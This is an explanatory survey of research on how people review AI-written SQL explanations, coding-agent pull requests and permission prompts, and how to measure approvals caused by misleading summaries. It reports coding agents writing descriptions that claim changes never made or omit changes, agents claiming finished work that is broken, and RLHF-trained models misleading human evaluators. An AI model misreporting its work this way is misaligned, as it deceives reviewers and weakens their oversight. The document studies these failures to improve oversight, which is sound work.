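The non-programmers arrived at the right query 75% of the time, which was as accurate as the experts who had written the original queries for the Spider dataset.

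The result also makes the scores in the other studies less certain. Ning and colleagues took their tasks from Spider, and so did the STEPS and SQLucid studies, so some answers counted as wrong may have been right, or the reverse. Ipeirotis and Zheng used a different dataset and checked all 12 reference queries. One belonged to another question, and the query for the Adam question didn't quite match the hint that participants saw.

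### Explanations written by rules or by models

STEPS and SQLucid use the same rules to explain a query. Software replaces each SQL keyword with a fixed phrase, such as "Return" for `SELECT` and "Sort the records based on" for `ORDER BY`, and builds one sentence for each part of the query. It then puts the sentences in the order the database runs those parts. This order is easier to follow because SQL begins with the columns to return, which the database selects near the end.

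The rules never use the original request, so the explanation can't describe what the user asked for instead of what the query does. The same query always gets the same explanation, and an expert can check the rules once rather than every explanation. In the SQLucid paper, Tian and colleagues argue that a model might invent steps that make no sense.

Explanations generated by rules can still leave out important details. One step in SQLucid's example is "Merge data in table flight and table travel." The step omits which columns link the tables, so a query that used the wrong ones might well get the same explanation. Elgohary and colleagues' templates make a similar simplification by assuming that a query links tables in the standard way, which is true of more than 96% of Spider's queries. But leaving out this detail is a problem because joins were also the part of the SQL that most often needed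 correction.

Explanations generated by rules can also be wrong. In an illustration from the same paper, the printed query lists all web browsers, sorted by how often they occur, but the explanation describes finding the one with the largest number. The printed query may just be missing a final `LIMIT 1`, which would make the explanation right. If the query is complete, the explanation is wrong, and a reader who saw only the English could not tell.

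Templates and rules are also limited in the queries they cover. The 57 templates in that study fit 85% of Spider's queries. The rules in STEPS can handle deeply nested queries, but only with the keywords that occur in Spider. A model can attempt to describe any query, and it can explain a step's purpose as well as its operation. BenchPress, which gives people model-written drafts, improved their descriptions of queries on private databases. But names or the request can also sway a model's description.

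No published experiment seems to have had people check the same queries with both kinds of explanation. Accuracy alone may not determine which is better, since even exact comments didn't significantly help programmers judge assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study. A literal explanation can also be too long to use. One query in the DecoVal paper contains 20 `SELECT` statements, and explaining each part in its own sentence would take dozens of steps.

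A combination that none of these studies tried might suit people who can't read SQL. DecoVal could replace each block's SQL with a description generated by rules, shown next to the model's question. For the faulty threshold block, the finance manager would see "What is the threshold for a given part?" beside "Return 20% of the average quantity of all orders," and could tell that they don't match without knowing any SQL.

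## Summaries and approvals in working software projects

Researchers know in advance which queries or assertions are wrong in an experiment, but nobody knows this in a working project, so they have to rely on the project's records, such as code changes, their English descriptions and whether each change was accepted. From these records, researchers can roughly count the descriptions that don't match the code and see which changes people accepted, but they can seldom tell whether the description influenced the decision.

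### Why reviewers lean on the description

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, usually with a title and a description in English. Another developer reviews it, may ask for corrections, and decides whether to *merge* it into the program. Coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands on their own, now open pull requests and write the descriptions. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub, a large site for sharing code, involve an agent, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*.

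The reviewer can check the description against the *diff*, a list of the lines that the change adds and deletes. But a diff doesn't explain the purpose of a change, and it may cover dozens of files. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) surveyed 64 developers, who valued a statement of purpose and an explanation of the code in most pull requests. The amount of code is another reason to rely on the description. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

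### A score for mismatched descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests that five agents had opened in public projects. That is too many to read, so they gave each one a score:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

- *Length* measures whether the description is long enough for the amount of code that changed.
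- *Files* measures whether the pull request changes the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests.
- *Task* measures whether the wording suits the type of work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

The researchers flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a description that scores 0 on files can total at most 0.6, so it is always flagged, but one that scores 0 only on length can still total 0.7 and pass.

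The score does not depend on what the code means. A description of the invoice rule that left out the auditors could get a perfect score if it had a sensible length, mentioned the right kind of file and suited the type of work.

Gong and colleagues flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Flagged ones accepted | Others accepted |
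|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Some of these groups are tiny. Claude Code had only two flagged pull requests, one of which was accepted.

Two annotators sorted 432 descriptions that matched their code only partly or not at all. Of these, 45.4% claimed a change that the agent had never made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholders or stock phrases. Claims of changes never made accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, whereas omissions were the most common type for Cursor and Devin. The overall 45.4% therefore depends heavily on how many of the mismatches came from Copilot.

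Developers also notice the first type in their own work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

The two main types, false claims and omissions, mislead a reviewer in different ways. If a change is described as adding the second login check to the invoice rule, but the code doesn't add it, the reviewer will believe that a gap is closed when it is still open. With an omission, such as the missing auditors, the reviewer sees nothing to object to.

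### How many mismatches there really were

Two of the researchers checked the score by labelling 600 pull requests by hand. Its precision was 0.742, so they agreed with about three-quarters of the flags. Its recall was 0.548, so it flagged only a little over half of the descriptions they judged clearly misaligned. At these rates, about 301 of the 406 flags would be correct (406 × 0.742). Those would be 54.8% of all the clear mismatches, which gives a rough total of 550, or 2.4% of all the pull requests.

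Even this figure is unreliable, because the 600 were not a random sample. The researchers *stratified* them, choosing set numbers from different agents, task types and score ranges. The published rates are consistent with 42 misaligned descriptions and 31 flagged by the score, 23 of them correctly. About 5% of the sample was therefore flagged, compared with 1.7% of all the pull requests. Because low scores were overrepresented, the recall looks better than it would be in ordinary use.

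The same sample supports a quite different estimate. Of the 569 descriptions that the score didn't flag, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If that rate held for all 22,841 unflagged pull requests, the score would have missed about 760 mismatches, and the total would be about 1,060, or 4.6%. But that could be too high, since the sample may also have over-represented borderline scores.

Two other choices probably lower the figures. The researchers counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned, and they picked the cutoff that worked best on the pull requests they had labelled, which tends to inflate the measured precision and recall. The 1.7% is best read as the rate of glaring mismatches. Liu and colleagues, checking by hand, found hallucinations in a much larger share of model-written commit messages, 14% to 22%.

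### Why flagged pull requests were rejected more often

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues associate this gap with reviewers' trust. Reviewers may well have rejected changes because they noticed that the descriptions were badly wrong, which would be reassuring.

But many of the flagged pull requests may have been unfinished. Projects accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent describes its plan and never does the work, the description will claim changes that aren't in the diff, and anyone would reject an empty pull request whatever its description said. Flagged pull requests also drew fewer comments than the others (0.37 on average against 0.64), so there is little sign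 that reviewers argued with the descriptions.

The gap is considerably smaller without Copilot. Projects accepted 107 of the other agents' 172 flagged pull requests, or 62%, compared with about 82% of their unflagged ones. The researchers still found an association between flagging and acceptance after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

Projects merged 115 flagged pull requests in all. Some may have been wrongful approvals, but the data can't show how many, because a reviewer might have ignored a bad description, read the code and found it good. Subtle errors are even harder to trace. A description with one false sentence about the code's behaviour would normally not be flagged. If a reviewer believed that sentence and merged the change, the pull request would count among the 80.0% of apparently consistent ones that projects accepted.

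Many of the acceptances in the collection that Gong and colleagues drew on may have involved no human reviewer, so they may not show how reviewers react to descriptions. The collection covers December 2024 to July 2025. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests on GitHub had no human review on record. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people.

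Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the changes. It is debatable whether this counts as independent review. If it does, agents' work gets more independent review than people's, and otherwise it gets less. This developer may also be the most easily reassured by a description that echoes the request.

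### Comparing agents' descriptions with people's

The mismatch rates would be easier to interpret with a human baseline, but Gong and colleagues studied only agents. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. They used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

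Agents did better than people on commit messages, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. They did slightly worse on pull request descriptions, at 0.86 against 0.88. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual steps precisely but are weaker at summarizing them.

The first comparison involves the code only indirectly. The researchers had an older model, CodeT5, write a message from the changed lines, then measured how closely the real message resembled it. The second comparison measures how closely the description resembles the commit messages, without reference to the code, so an agent that makes a false claim in a commit message and repeats it in the description will score well.

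*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared pull request descriptions directly with the diffs and found that agents' descriptions matched slightly better than people's. Average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one embedding model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with another. The study included only merged pull requests, which excludes most unfinished work. People's changes also tended to touch more files, which probably makes them harder to describe.

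Differences this small are weak evidence about accuracy. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model instead of their score, it flagged 60.0% of all the pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were right. They used a different model from the other two studies, but it has the same basic weakness. "Admits auditors" and "excludes auditors" will usually get similar embeddings because they are about the same subject. It is still unknown whether agents' descriptions are less faithful than people's.

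### What reviewers say they rely on

Reviewers report that they already discount what agents write. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% had less initial trust in code written by AI. The practitioners also ranked eight review activities by the time they spent on them. Working out the intent from the description ranked first for people's pull requests but fourth for AI's, behind reasoning about the logic, checking the tests and looking at the surrounding code.

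Few respondents would approve a change based on an explanation. For pull requests written by people, 15.9% said an explanation is what usually convinces them that they have checked enough. For those written by AI, 8.8% said so, a difference that could be due to chance. More respondents wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves for AI's pull requests (55.2%) than for people's (28.5%). One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

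A misleading description would do limited harm if reviewers behaved this way, but these are reports of what people do, and checking every critical case takes time. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

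### Permission to act

Long before it opens a pull request, an agent may need approval to run a command, read a file or connect to another service. The artifact here is the command, which takes effect as soon as the developer agrees. Its effects may never appear in the diff. For example, a command that deletes a customer database can leave the program's code unchanged.

Wu and colleagues examined whether developers who review code carefully also review approval requests carefully. Of the 202 developers who answered the question about code review, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.38), but the data are also consistent with a moderate difference in either direction.

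The 61% includes any developer who often approved even one of seven types of action without careful review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. The developers were also describing their habits from memory, and none of the approvals is known to have been wrong.

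Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. But 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavier use of agents doesn't seem to explain this, because the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for usage.

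Reading an approval request closely doesn't always help, because the request may not show what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, so the reviewer can't judge the request even though it shows the exact command. A faithful paraphrase would have to describe what the script does.

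### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests. Judging the reviewers requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

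Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 910 approved it, though nothing dangerous ran. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

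This is much worse than the bias towards accepting in the experiments with assertions and game rules, where people knew their task was to judge the text. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. They were also working in a test environment, where their own files were not at risk, and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was introducing an automatic check to replace the prompts. It reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands.

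*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their own interviews and survey that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from the testers' approvals in Anthropic's experiment would learn to allow dangerous commands.

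Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic says that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are closer than permission prompts to the paraphrases that the finance manager reads, so the figure offers some hope that people engage with an English account when it comes at the right moment. But a rejection may only mean that the user has changed their mind or prefers another approach. And when a user accepts a plan, the code doesn't exist yet, so the agent can still write something that the plan didn't describe.

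## How to measure approvals caused by a misleading summary

A company that uses model-written summaries for approvals may know how often the summaries are wrong. Khatib and colleagues, for example, found that about one in seven of GPT-5.2's summaries failed to reveal a deliberate change to the code. But the company can't work out from that figure how often reviewers approve something they should have refused, or how often the summary is the reason. Nobody seems to have measured either rate directly. The evidence on how to measure them mostly concerns decisions, and much of it comes from inspection work such as baggage screening.

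### From summary errors to wrongful approvals

The calculation needs four numbers:

- *q* is the share of artifacts that are faulty.
- *e* is the share of faulty artifacts whose paraphrase hides the fault.
- *a₁* is how often reviewers approve a faulty artifact when the paraphrase shows the fault.
- *a₂* is how often they approve a faulty artifact when the paraphrase hides the fault.

The share of all artifacts that end in a wrongful approval is

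wrongful approvals = q × [(1 − e) × a₁ + e × a₂]

As an illustration, suppose a company reviews 1,000 access rules, with q = 0.10, e = 0.15, a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.9.

| Paraphrase | Faulty rules | Approval rate | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the fault | 85 | 30% | 25.5 |
| Hides the fault | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
| All | 100 | 39% | 39 |

The misleading paraphrases did not cause all of the 13.5 approvals in the second row. Reviewers would have approved 30% of those 15 rules, or 4.5, even if the paraphrase had shown the fault. The paraphrases caused the other 9:

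approvals due to the paraphrase = q × e × (a₂ − a₁)

Although 15% of the faulty rules had a misleading paraphrase, the paraphrases caused wrongful approvals for only 0.9% of all the rules. The other 30 wrongful approvals would have happened anyway.

In this example, better reviewing would help the company more than better summaries. Halving e would reduce the 39 wrongful approvals to 34.5, while halving a₁ would reduce them to about 26. But halving a₁ would also raise the number caused by misleading paraphrases from 9 to about 11, because a paraphrase causes a wrongful approval only when the reviewer would otherwise have caught the fault. If reviewers approved everything they saw, a₁ and a₂ would be equal, and even very misleading paraphrases would cause no wrongful approvals.

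A published error rate for summaries is usually a poor estimate of e. Most such rates come from summaries of ordinary code, which may have no fault for a summary to obscure, and they include errors that wouldn't affect a decision. The formula also leaves out good rules that a reviewer refuses because a misleading paraphrase makes them look faulty, so a company should count those refusals separately.

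Estimating a₂ − a₁ from a company's records is also risky. Subtle faults are probably harder for a model to describe and harder for a reviewer to notice. Reviewers might therefore approve more of the rules with misleading paraphrases even if the paraphrases had no effect. A fair comparison needs two paraphrases of the same faulty rule, one that shows the fault and one that hides it, randomly assigned to reviewers.

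### Ability and inclination

A reviewer who refuses everything never makes a wrongful approval, but is useless. *Signal detection theory* accounts for this by measuring the ability to tell good from bad (*sensitivity*) separately from the tendency to favor one answer (the *criterion*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how well people catch errors by AI systems.

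For approvals, a *hit* is the rejection of a faulty artifact, and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a sound one. The two measures are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell good from bad at all. A positive criterion c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

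The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example about memory tests that applies equally well to approvals. Suppose reviewer A rejects 84% of faulty rules and 16% of sound ones, while reviewer B rejects 50% and 2%. Both distinguish faulty rules from sound ones about equally well (d′ is about 2), but B leans heavily towards approval. (The encyclopedia's formula for c, which measures this leaning, lacks a minus sign that its description of the example requires.) If half the rules are faulty, A is right 84% of the time and B 74%. If only 10% are faulty, A is still right 84% of the time, but B is right 93% of the time. A company that scored its reviewers by percentage correct would then prefer B, even though B approves half of the faulty rules.

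In Kaufman and Murali's experiment with programmers, participants rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.615 and a criterion (c) of about 0.33. With that sensitivity, someone shown a correct and an incorrect assertion side by side would pick the correct one about 67% of the time. The positive criterion means participants leaned towards approval.

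The same calculation gives very different results for individual functions:

| Function | Incorrect assertions rejected | Correct assertions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Common elements of two lists | 10% | 8% | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Strings of brackets | 82% | 82% | 0.0 | −0.92 |
| Three whole numbers | 75% | 18% | 1.6 | 0.13 |

Participants could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones for either the brackets function or the common elements function. They rejected almost every assertion for brackets, which made them look very good at spotting the incorrect one, and accepted almost every assertion for common elements, which made them look very bad at it. The figures for single functions are rough because few people judged each assertion. Pooling people with different criteria also tends to understate how well a typical person can tell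 correct assertions from incorrect ones.

If only 10% of the assertions had been incorrect and participants had behaved in the same way, they would have approved 51 incorrect and 665 correct assertions out of every 1,000. About 7.1% of the approved assertions would have been incorrect, down from 10% before the review. Participants would also have rejected about 235 correct assertions. Being stricter would not have helped much. They would have had to reject about 59% of the correct assertions to reject 80% of the incorrect ones, unless they also got better at telling the two apart.

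A paraphrase could change how often reviewers approve faulty items or how often they reject correct ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had supposedly been checked, and the researchers varied how thorough the described check was. The models caught almost every error regardless of the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Two of the five models barely changed. People may well trust a detailed account more, not less, so an experiment with people should report both rates.

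### An experiment with four arms

Suppose again that the finance manager asked for a rule that lets only accountants who have passed the second login check read invoices, and that the rule also admits auditors. A suitable experiment would give every reviewer the request, along with one of the following:

| Arm | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Artifact alone | The rule in the policy language |
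| Faithful paraphrase alone | "Accountants and auditors who have passed the second login check may read invoices" |
| Unfaithful paraphrase alone | "Accountants who have passed the second login check may read invoices" |
| Paraphrase with artifact | The rule and one of the two paraphrases, chosen at random |

For faulty rules, the approval rate with the unfaithful paraphrase minus the rate with the faithful one gives a₂ − a₁. The artifact-alone arm measures how well people judge the rule without any English. The last arm tests whether people who can check the rule judge it correctly despite a misleading sentence. Only reviewers who can read the policy language should be in the two arms that show the rule, but people like the finance manager can be in the other two.

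The experiment also needs sound rules, most of them with faithful paraphrases. Someone who sees only English can't distinguish a sound rule from a faulty one whose paraphrase repeats the request, so a₂ should be close to the approval rate for sound rules. A person who saw only reassuring paraphrases would soon learn to approve everything, so each reviewer in the English-only arms should get a mixture of paraphrases, without seeing the same rule twice. The arm with both texts needs separate participants, because anyone who catches a paraphrase contradicting its rule is likely to distrust later ones.

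The paraphrases should come from the kind of model the company uses. Researchers could generate many for each faulty rule, then choose two of similar length and style, one that shows the fault and one that hides it. Misleading paraphrases written by the researchers themselves might be more or less persuasive than a model's.

Besides the decision, the researchers should record the reason for each rejection and the reviewer's confidence. The reason matters because a reviewer who objects to something harmless hasn't found the fault. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the rejections of faulty recommendations named the real problem. Confidence, recorded on a scale from "certainly refuse" to "certainly approve", shows whether a misleading paraphrase makes people surer of a wrong answer, and how results would change if the company approved only what reviewers were sure about.

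The third is time. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that time saved means little unless it is reported together with the errors that get through, because skipping checks is an easy way to save time. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. The tool is worth using only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03) to deal with later. A company could make the same calculation for reading a paraphrase instead of the rule.

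Lijo also recommends that an independent auditor check the results without knowing which ones involved AI. In this experiment, someone should check every rule, including those believed to be sound, because test sets often contain unplanned faults. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly rejected a rule with such a fault would count as raising a false alarm.

### How often faults should appear

About half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were incorrect. This proportion gives the most information per participant, but faults are probably much rarer in most workplaces, and people are more likely to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%.

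This *low-prevalence effect* comes mostly from a change in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned much further towards answering that there was no target, which in a review means approval. Sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

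The research is about searching images, so its findings may not apply to reading rules. But if programmers with a d′ of 0.615 moved their criterion from 0.33 to 1, they would reject only 24% of the incorrect assertions instead of 49%. If 10% of all assertions were incorrect, about 8.5% of the approved ones would be incorrect, so the earlier figure of 7.1% may be too low.

Researchers should match the workplace as closely as they can, including what reviewers learn about their mistakes. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they were right, feedback that few workplaces can give. Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate also matter. Lijo had an AI reviewer check reports that each contained nine figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per report and let a wrong figure through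 in 22.5% of reports, instead of none.

A realistic fault rate can be impractical to test in a single session. Kaufman and Murali's participants spent a little over two minutes on each assertion, and people in their pilot lost attention after ten. At that speed, 100 assertions with a single faulty one would take almost four hours. A compromise is to test one group with 50% faults and another with 10%, and compare their criteria. That would at least show whether the results from the 50% group are likely to be too optimistic.

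### How many faulty artifacts are enough

If a small trial produces no wrongful approvals, the true rate could still be fairly high. The *rule of three* gives a limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that if no harmful event occurs among n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The rule comes from asking how high a rate p could be if there were still a 5% chance of seeing no events:

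(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers wrongly approve none of 300 faulty rules, they probably approve fewer than about 1% of faulty rules overall. But if the 300 are ordinary rules, of which 10% are faulty, only about 30 could have been wrongly approved, and reviewers might still approve up to 10% of faulty rules. To include 300 faulty rules, a sample of ordinary rules would need to contain about 3,000.

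For very small samples, the exact formula is better than the shortcut. If reviewers approved none of six faulty rules, for example, the upper limit would be 39%.

Comparing two arms requires a different calculation. If a misleading paraphrase raised approvals of faulty rules from 30% to 90%, a dozen or so judgments of faulty rules in each arm would usually be enough to detect the effect. To detect an increase from 50% to 60%, each arm would need about 390. (Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.)

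These sample sizes are minimums because they treat every judgment as independent, while one person's judgments tend to be similar. If each person judged ten faulty rules and the correlation between any two of that person's judgments was 0.1, the study would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 740 per arm. The study should also include many different faults. If 300 people all judged the same five, the researchers would learn little about any others.

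### Planting faults in ordinary work

A company can avoid the time limits of an experiment by planting faults among the artifacts its reviewers handle every day. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener that the threat was artificial once they spot it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require this system, and that screeners who score below a set standard in a month must take more training. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests simulated anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

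For approvals, the company could add a small fault to a sound rule or reuse a fault that once reached customers. Old faults are more realistic, though reviewers may remember them. The usual model would then describe the faulty rule, and auditors would record whether the description hid the fault, which gives an estimate of e. To estimate a₂ − a₁, the company would still need to assign faithful and misleading descriptions at random. The system must also prevent every planted rule from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves it.

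Planting faults can change the behaviour the company wants to measure. Suppose a reviewer normally sees 10 faulty rules among 1,000 a year, and the company adds 50 more faulty rules. The share of faulty rules rises from 1% to 5.7%, so the reviewer may become more careful. That is good for safety, but the measured approval rate will probably be lower than without the planted faults.

The benefit may also be limited to the kind of error that is planted. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, people searched for rare letters among similar shapes. Adding extra trials with a known target helped them find that target in the ordinary trials. When people had two letters to look for and the extra trials contained only one, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that plants only rules without a login check may therefore train its reviewers to look for the login check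 while they still miss unwanted auditors. Its results would then make its reviewing look better than it is.

Other findings on planted targets are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such rise. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening in simulated breast screening. For an important rule, a second reviewer might be a better safeguard than planted faults, though planted faults would still help the company measure how well the reviewers are doing.

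### Why a measured rate may not last

All four numbers in the formula can change. A new model may hide fewer faults, as GPT-5.2 did compared with GPT-4 in the mutation test, or it may write longer, more complicated rules that are harder to describe. A company that moves from single access rules to whole cloud configurations can't assume its old results still apply.

Better models can also make reviewers less careful. Suppose a new model halves the share of faulty rules in the earlier example from 10% to 5%, and reviewers respond by approving 60% of visible faults instead of 30%. Wrongful approvals would fall only from 39 to about 32 per 1,000 rules. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, reviewers choose how long to check by weighing their time against the harm of a missed error. The rate of missed errors then stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI is good enough that checking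 is no longer worth the time. Real reviewers may not calculate so carefully, and their habits can change much faster than models do. Within a single session, Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command.

Training can make a model's text more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training models to win human approval led people to approve more wrong answers, though the answers were hardly more accurate. The same might happen if a company used its reviewers' approvals to train the model that writes the summaries. A summary that repeats the request is likely to win approval whether or not the rule is right, so the training could reward summaries that hide faults. The company could check for this by keeping a varied set of rules with planted faults out of the training data and comparing how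 often reviewers approve those rules before and after each model update.
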